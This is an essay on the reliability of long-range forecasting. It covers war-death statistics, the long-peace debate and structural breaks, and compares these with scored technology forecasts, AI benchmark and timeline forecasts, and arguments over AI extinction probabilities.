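In this power-law model, the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−0.53), so raising x tenfold makes such wars only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset illustrates this with human height. If heights in a country the size of the United States followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

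A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, so however long the record, the next very large war can still raise the average sharply. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyzed 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, and their estimates implied an infinite average. No war can kill more people than are alive, so they corrected for that limit. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's world population, the estimated average was then about 37 million deaths. On these figures, a forecaster who simply averaged the recorded conflicts of that size would expect about half as many deaths.

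The war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, accounted for about 95,000 of the roughly 153,000 battle deaths worldwide in 2025, based on figures from Uppsala University.

Gleditsch replies that forecasters can concentrate on other events. He contrasts "black swans", which forecasters cannot predict from past events, with "white swans", which they can. If white swans are more numerous, predicting them may be more useful for many purposes. That is a good argument for an aid agency deciding where to send staff, but it helps less with estimating the expected number of deaths, which depends mainly on the few largest wars.

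### Whether large wars have become rarer

A forecast for the coming decades needs a base rate for large wars, and researchers disagree about which period to estimate it from. Many see the years since 1945 as a "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that this peace was part of a centuries-long decline in many kinds of violence. If the decline is real and lasting, forecasters should give little weight to the wars before 1945.

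Clauset asked how surprising the long peace would be if nothing had changed. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then kept the actual starting year of every war but gave each one a size drawn at random from all 95. He repeated this many times to produce alternative histories with no built-in trend in how deadly wars were. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, so by this test the long peace could easily be luck. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939.

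Clauset found that the peace would have to last about another 100 years after 2003 before luck became an unlikely explanation, or 100 to 140 years in the figures he gave Nautilus. He extended the simulations beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the historical rate, and compared them with a future in which large wars continued to occur only once every 12.8 years. He would count the peace as a trend only once that future had fewer large wars than 95% of the simulations. With no large wars at all after 2003, reaching that threshold would have taken only a few decades less.

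The wait is so long because large wars are rare under either assumption. A century would have about 13 of them at the average rate for 1823–2003, and about eight at the post-war rate. Even if the true average were 13, a century would have eight or fewer about 10% of the time.

But this also means that the test would probably miss a real but moderate decline. Clauset accepts this and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change. Regional changes may also have balanced out in the worldwide total, since Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The model gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a century, but it assumes that nothing has changed, so this figure cannot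 be evidence that nothing has changed.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar result by measuring the gaps between wars. Conflicts with at least five million deaths were on average 93 years apart, so sixty years without one would happen by chance about half the time. When they scale past deaths to today's population, the average gap falls to 35 years and the probability to about 18%. Neither probability is low enough to establish a decline. In their abstract they describe the results as "at variance" with claims of a long peace, but in the body of the paper they write more cautiously that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change.

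Much of the dispute is about whether to adjust war deaths for world population. Pinker did, which makes old wars look larger. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population everywhere, as if doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Others think the risk to each person is the right measure. Human Progress published a summary of a study that repeated Clauset's comparison using battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, under a heading that war had declined.

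The number of wars also depends on how many countries could fight one another. Fifty countries form 1,225 possible pairs and 200 form 19,900, so as the number of countries grows, wars per pair will fall even if the number of wars stays constant. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller saw this differently, noting in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that the world had moved from a few large countries to many smaller, weaker ones with fewer opportunities to fight. He therefore looked at how often states used force after allowing for distance and political relevance, and did not accept that seventy years without a major war meant the danger had passed.

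Pinker replied to Taleb in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his own book already had 21 pages on how historians overinterpret trends in war and a dozen on the thick-tailed distribution of war sizes. He and his critics therefore agree on more of the statistics than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree about how much can be learned from other evidence, such as the fall in other kinds of violence and the spread of trade, alliances and democracy. Clauset takes this evidence seriously, but points out that alliances can break up and democracies can become autocracies.

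People have been wrongly confident before that war was declining. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who in 1858 thought war's steady decline was obvious to any reader. The First World War began 56 years later. Since counts of wars cannot settle whether large wars have become less frequent, a forecaster should probably calculate their base rate from the whole record and allow that the true rate may now be lower.

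### When the causes change

Structural forecasts assume each condition will keep the effect it had in the past. A lasting change in those effects is called a structural break. For instance, factional politics might be very dangerous while two superpowers are arming rival groups and much less so afterwards. A model fitted to the first period would give the wrong probabilities for the second, even with perfect information about every country. This may partly explain why the share of onsets in the Task Force model's riskiest fifth fell from 86% to 35%.

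Such breaks are hard to recognise at the time because crises are rare. Suppose the world has had an average of two onsets a year, and the true average rises to three. Even if exactly three occur every year, it takes seven years to reach a total that would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring under the old average. A change in the effect of one condition takes longer to detect, because the evidence comes only from the countries with that condition.

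Forecasters can reduce the error from changing causes by refitting their models to recent data. Baillie and colleagues used the latest 25 years, which would contain about 65 onsets at the average rate in their data. A ten-year window would adapt faster but contain only about 26, too few to estimate several effects reliably. Refitting cannot correct a forecast that has already been published. The 2050 projection depends on the causes of conflict in 1970–2009 continuing to apply for four decades.

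Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. Shawn Davies of Uppsala University sees this as a sign of changes in the global security order. He may be right, but this apparent break calls for the same caution as the long peace, because three years is a short time, 25 deaths is a low threshold for counting a conflict, and some of the conflicts are connected, with Israel taking part in two of them.

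It is also easy to claim a structural break after a forecast has failed. In 1993 the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that conflicts after the Cold War would mainly follow the borders between civilisations. He thought violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely because both peoples were Slavic and mostly Orthodox. In a lecture five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Gleditsch noted that a defender could say Huntington was right at the time and that the common identity later weakened. But if shared identities can weaken that much within thirty years, they are a poor basis for a forecast. Gleditsch still gives Huntington credit for making a prediction in advance, whereas many people call an event predictable only after it has happened.

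The start of a particular war may be unpredictable even if nothing about its causes has changed. Gleditsch describes an argument for this by the political scientist Erik Gartzke. Two governments in a dispute can usually both gain from a settlement, since war would hurt both. But neither knows exactly what the other would accept, so one may offer too little, and then they fight. The outcome therefore depends on information that the governments themselves lack and that an outside forecaster is unlikely to have. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar view from the conflict researcher Thomas Chadefaux, who attributes the difficulty to the strategic nature of conflict as well as to poor methods.

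Financial markets provide some evidence that wars are hard to predict. Investors have strong reasons to anticipate them, but Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, report Chadefaux's finding that government bond yields usually reflected too little risk of war and then moved sharply once fighting began. Murphy and colleagues are still optimistic about forecasting, because they think larger datasets and machine learning are revealing regular patterns behind outbreaks that once looked random.

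Gartzke's argument is compatible with some of this optimism because it covers whether a dispute ends in war, not which countries have disputes. Gleditsch points out that territorial disputes tend to recur between the same states and that formal agreements can often settle them. A forecaster could have known that Russia and Ukraine were a dangerous pair without knowing that Russia would invade in February 2022.

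### Forecasts built on other forecasts

A structural forecast of violence in 2050 depends on forecasts of the conditions in 2050, such as infant mortality and political rights. This is a small problem for infant mortality, which changes slowly and has mostly kept falling as expected, but a much bigger one for politics. In the projections of African violence to 2065 described earlier, a one-point loss on a seven-point scale of political rights raised the expected number of violent events by 40%. An error of two points would nearly double that number, and few people would claim to be able to predict a country's political rights forty years ahead to within two points.

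Even current conditions can be hard to measure. Murphy and colleagues, citing Cederman and Weidmann, note that many countries lack key data. In half of African states, nationally representative surveys of living standards are an average of 6.5 years apart, and one group of researchers could not make forecasts for a third of African countries because data were missing. The gaps tend to be largest in poor countries, where conflict is most common.

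The Task Force's model used a measure of state discrimination against minorities that nobody has updated since 2009. Baillie and colleagues conclude that the model can no longer make new predictions, however good its formula. They used only public data that is regularly updated, so their forecasts can continue, but this excludes some conditions that probably matter.

A model can also look accurate or inaccurate depending on which database its author uses to score it, because the records of outcomes are uncertain. For Mexico in 2021, the conflict database ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths, while one of Uppsala's datasets counted 28, mainly because ACLED includes killings by unnamed armed groups. Automated coding adds other errors. Murphy and colleagues mention a system that processed an article about a hippo attack at Victoria Falls and recorded a clash between Zimbabwe and the United States.

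### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any influential forecast and make it wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the reaction and publish the figure that will be correct once people have responded.

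Suppose a country has a 40% risk of civil war if nobody acts, and that outside governments reduce the risk by half of whatever figure F they read. The actual risk is then

risk = 40% − 0.5 × F

A forecast of 40% would be too high, because the risk would then fall to 20%. A forecast of about 27% would be correct, because the risk would then fall by about 13 percentage points, from 40% to 27%.

But this does not always work. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government acts only if the forecast is above 50%, and its action always succeeds. A high forecast then prevents the event and a low one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. Making two forecasts, one with the action and one without it, removes the contradiction, though events can test only one of them.

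Warnings that prevent the wars they predict have probably had little effect on the accuracy of political violence forecasts. A warning prevents a war only if someone believes it, acts on it and succeeds. Murphy and colleagues recall that foreign governments failed to respond before the Rwandan genocide of 1994, despite ample evidence of the danger. In Ethiopia, most foreign governments did not see the danger before Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019, sent troops into Tigray in 2020.

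A rough calculation suggests that prevention would make a model look only slightly less accurate. If 100 warnings would otherwise be followed by ten crises, and governments act on a third of the warnings and halve the risk in those cases, they prevent an average of 1.7 crises. The share of correct warnings then falls from 10% to 8.3%. These assumptions allow for more prevention than the cases above suggest. Prevention alone could explain the Task Force model's decline only if governments had stopped about nine in ten of the crises that would otherwise have occurred in the countries it flagged.

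In a single country the effect could be much larger. In simulations by Hegre, Nygård and Ræder, a large, poor country with a recent history of major war kept violence at a low level from 2015 to 2018. It then had five fewer years of conflict over the next two decades than if the violence had continued unabated. But the 2050 projection covers 169 countries, so even this success would lower the average share of countries in conflict by only about 0.15 percentage points. Successful prevention would also have made that projection too pessimistic, but it actually forecast too little conflict.

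## How long-range forecasts about technology and AI have scored

The record of conflict forecasts is only indirect evidence about AI forecasts. Decades of technology forecasts, along with the AI forecasts that have already come due, provide some direct evidence. However, the scored technology forecasts made ten to fifty years ahead almost never included probabilities, and the scored AI forecasts that did include them were mostly made one to three years ahead.

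### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, so in 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts that people had made ten or more years ahead. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* concludes that it is hard to learn much from them, mainly because of how people wrote them down.

Many long-range technology forecasts are too vague to score clearly. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from that year was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. This came true in 1997 if beating people at chess is enough, but not if the machine has to be generally intelligent.

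Precise forecasts can also be uncheckable. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Muehlhauser's researchers found no figures for exactly that year, and it is unclear where a city's boundaries lie.

Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words are a poor substitute because they leave the odds unclear. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Most collections of forecasts also lack a simple benchmark, so nobody can tell whether the predictions were difficult.

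Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as 13 years wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The study also included a forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which doesn't predict when anything would first happen. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

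Open Philanthropy's review did correct the common belief that Tetlock's 2005 book showed expert accuracy falling to chance after five years. The experts' resolution score fell only from 0.027 for forecasts of one or two years to 0.021 for longer ones, mostly three to five years. Open Philanthropy later updated the review to mention Tetlock's 25-year study, which avoids most of these faults but does not cover AI.

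### Technology forecasts ten to fifty years ahead

Studies that scored collections of technology forecasts have found very different success rates. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise several of these studies in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. In one, led by Fye, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, compared with 14% of those made further ahead. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 20-year forecast could therefore be off by six years and a three-year forecast by less than one, so the long-range forecasts did worse despite having a wider margin of error.

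Kott and Perconti found "quite high" accuracy for 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020, which they took from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions. A prediction counted as true if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army used it. Unlike in Fye's study, a prediction was not marked wrong if the technology arrived early. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two results. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions that were too vague to assess, which would tend to favour careful authors.

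Predictions about computing tend to be more accurate than predictions about other technologies. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts of information technology were significantly more accurate than forecasts of technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. Albright found that, of the predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% were correct for computers and communications, compared with less than half in every other field.

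Predictions by futurists who were not famous for their accuracy are a useful test, because nobody remembers these futurists only for their correct predictions. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked a research firm, Arb, to score nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and excludes those the scorers found ambiguous.

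| Writer | All correct | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected cars that travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky calls the three writers' combined record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust because people put far more work into them.

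He had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, and the scores could also support a harsher one. If the ambiguous predictions count as misses, the overall accuracy rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the writer's average time horizon. Only 18 scored predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated, and 11 of these were correct. The scorers also knew the outcomes when they judged how difficult the predictions had been, and a correct prediction can easily seem obvious in hindsight.

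The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions allow a cleaner comparison of 10-year and 20-year forecasts, because he made them all at the same time. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. Kurzweil mostly overestimated how fast technology would advance. In the past few years, AI forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress.

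### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament on threats to humanity, known as the XPT. The 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for good arguments.

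The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The newsletter Predictions objected that this makes the long-range forecasts more like opinion polls. The objection seems right about what the scores can show, because a participant can predict the others' answers well even if all of them are wrong about the future.

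According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

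They also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by a given year affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

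Naming a judge avoids the vagueness that Muehlhauser complained about, but it also makes the forecast depend on Bostrom's opinions. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for 2100 than for 2050, which suggests that they disagreed more about how soon AGI could arrive than about whether it is possible.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument between the two sides hardly changed anyone's mind. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

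A different sample of AI experts might have given quite different answers. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. About half of all the experts dropped out of the tournament, against 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

The answers also depended on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that this would happen by 2100. The second estimate should have been at least as high as the first, because any such year before 2070 also falls before 2100. The 2070 question used the label "transformative AI", which may have led people to think about AI and forget about the growth rate. The effect was even larger in a survey of the public, where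 estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds instead of percentages.

### How the AI questions have turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
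|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (school and professional exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the experts' probability for all of them together would be about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour. But the results are far from independent, because progress in language models contributed to all of them. The right ratio is between 2 and 65, and probably nearer the low end.

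Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

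Earlier contests had already shown the same error on AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. After one year, AI had reached high scores that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, as Steinhardt describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Forecasters underestimated progress again the next year.

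Steinhardt's contests show less clearly whether experts or generalists were better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts at first underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus were the best calibrated. Experts therefore seem to have a modest advantage on AI benchmarks, perhaps because they correct their mistakes sooner.

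AI researchers have made similar errors in surveys. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning experts when AI would be able to write a high school history essay and when it would answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years, but ChatGPT came out that November.

Forecasts about AI still have some value. Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its platform and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. It disputes an earlier claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were close to chance, saying that the claim relied on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus was assessing its own forecasts, but beating a naive baseline is a fairly modest claim.

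Individual XPT forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

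These results cover two or three years and help little in deciding whom to believe about 2100. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The questions due in 2030 will test forecasts over about eight years, including forecasts of the share of people in work and the share of American output that comes from software. High AI test scores do not guarantee large economic effects, and these questions will show whether forecasters underestimated those effects too.

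### How AI timelines have moved

Most forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people cannot be scored yet, but we can see how they have changed. The table combines figures collected by Hadshar with the newest survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). "Transformative" AI means AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

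| Year of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Survey of AI experts | Human-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| 2018 | Survey of AI experts | Human-level machine intelligence | 2068 |
| 2019 | Survey of AI experts | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| 2022 | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Transformative AI | 2040 |
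| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | 2060 |
| 2022 | XPT AI experts | "Advanced AI" | 2046 |
| 2026 | Panel of experts | AI better than top professionals | 2050 |
| 2026 | Panel of superforecasters | AI better than top professionals | 2047 |

The dates have moved closer by less than people often assume, and changing definitions make the size of the shift hard to judge. "Advanced AI" in the XPT had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old Atari game. The 2026 panel, which answered in April and May, used a much more demanding definition. The AI had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A more demanding definition should give a later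 date, so the superforecasters' move from 2060 to 2047 probably understates how much their views changed, and the experts' apparent move from 2046 to 2050 may not be a real delay.

The 2026 dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Given that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Their overall probability is therefore about 40% by 2050, and a rough interpolation puts it at 50% around 2057. These calculations treat the group's medians as if they came from one person. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence.

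The panel answered one question twice, which allows a fairer comparison. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters raised their ratings more. That was reasonable, since they had underestimated AI by more, but it doesn't show that the new ratings are right.

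### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation did well in the XPT, and many published AI timelines rely on it. A popular trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project has used this measure to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the forecast dates have moved slightly earlier.

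The 2026 panel also forecast METR's measure, and a model came close to one of its year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

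The experts' longer forecast on the same measure was even more cautious. They gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to eight, but the experts allowed about eight months for the first step and at least three years for the second. At a constant pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though that is a looser standard than 80% success on METR's tests.

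Expecting a trend to slow can be reasonable, since trends do change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, sixfold annual growth multiplies sales by 216 and 2.5-fold growth multiplies them by about 16, so someone who extended the 2023 rate would have overestimated sales of computing power by a factor of about 14. After ten years at these rates, the factor would be more than 6,000.

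The error is much smaller when forecasting the date at which computing power will reach a given level than when forecasting its level at a given date. Computing power grows a hundredfold in 2.6 years at the faster rate and in five years at the slower one, so the forecaster gets the date wrong by less than two and a half years. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive also depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which nobody knows. Being unsure of that amount by a factor of a million adds 15 years of uncertainty at the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, and more if growth slows further.

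A forecaster's score also depends on what is measured. Growth in chip sales slowed while AI did better on tests than forecasters expected, so a forecaster could have been too optimistic about the inputs and too pessimistic about the results. Timelines that depend on computing power are especially sensitive to the choice of inputs. Cotra's 2020 model gave a 46% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of her inputs with the XPT superforecasters' forecasts but kept her estimate of how much computing power was needed, the model gave about 20%.

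## Which lessons from conflict forecasting apply to advanced AI

Structural conflict forecasts ranked countries by risk fairly well but poorly predicted timing, new outbreaks and the worldwide level of violence. AI forecasters face several of the same difficulties, so part of this record probably applies to them. However, they lack the large set of past cases that made the country rankings possible, and they have better measurements of what drives the changes they forecast.

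### Where the two fields are alike

Forecasts in both fields get few independent tests. The Arab uprisings made forecasts for several countries wrong at once, and the most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies that use similar methods and chips. Someone who is right about one company's models will usually be right about the others', so a run of correct AI forecasts is weaker evidence than the same number of correct forecasts about unrelated events.

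The causes behind past trends can change in both conflict and AI. The Political Instability Task Force's model lost much of its accuracy within a decade. Some AI forecasters expect a break in the trend and build their forecasts around it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, which would make many patterns from earlier data useless.

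A few wars cause most battle deaths, and a few scenarios, most of them never observed, would account for most of the harm AI could do. Good forecasts of ordinary years are therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast the largest wars or the most harmful AI scenarios.

Outcomes are harder to define for AI than for conflict. Uppsala's threshold of 25 battle deaths is arbitrary, but the same programme applies it every year. AGI has no comparable standard. Forecasters on Metaculus once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with this forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used a much stricter definition and will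 treat AGI as achieved once more than half of its own members agree that it exists.

Timing is also harder to forecast than direction. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. At the time, three of them had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. By November their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026. The forecasters expected radical change throughout, but their agreement about direction doesn't guarantee that they are right, since the 2050 projection got the direction of worldwide conflict wrong.

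### Where they differ

Hegre's group estimated its model from more than 6,000 country-years of peace and conflict. Nobody has observed a case of transformative AI, so there is no agreed base rate, which counts heavily against long-range AI forecasts. Researchers disagree much less about base rates for war. Clauset's long-run and post-war rates for large wars differ only by a factor of 1.6. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which one group put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

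AI forecasters get new data more often than conflict forecasters do. Figures for chips, spending and test scores appear every few months or even weeks, while many poor countries go years without a survey of living standards. Forecasters who get such quick feedback, as the 2026 panel did, can correct their errors, which is a good reason to trust their short-range forecasts more.

But this feedback mostly concerns what AI can do, while the deepest disagreements are about what will follow. Asterisk reports that people from both sides of the debate looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and found none. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* group thinks strong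 AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten. We cannot use benchmark scores to tell which view is right if both views predict the same scores.

Conditional forecasts may help connect the two. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions occurs, researchers can check the forecasts that depended on it.

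People can also act on AI forecasts more easily than on most conflict forecasts, because a few companies and governments control the leading systems. This could make AI forecasts more useful, but also makes them harder to score. For example, the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. If governments intervene and AGI arrives late, the delay will not refute the forecast.

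The problem is worse for forecasts of catastrophe. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. The risk from an asteroid if nobody acts is well defined, because its path does not depend on people. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what "no action" would mean. Suppose a forecaster expects a 20% risk if companies do little about safety and 2% if they do a lot, and considers the two equally likely. The overall forecast is 11%, which is not the risk under either course, so a government would learn more from the two separate figures.

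### Whether probabilities of catastrophe should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI forecasters have neither, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

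They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. In their view, a democratic state should not base such restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

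They argue that a good track record does not solve the problem, because it cannot show whether someone overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know and report the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

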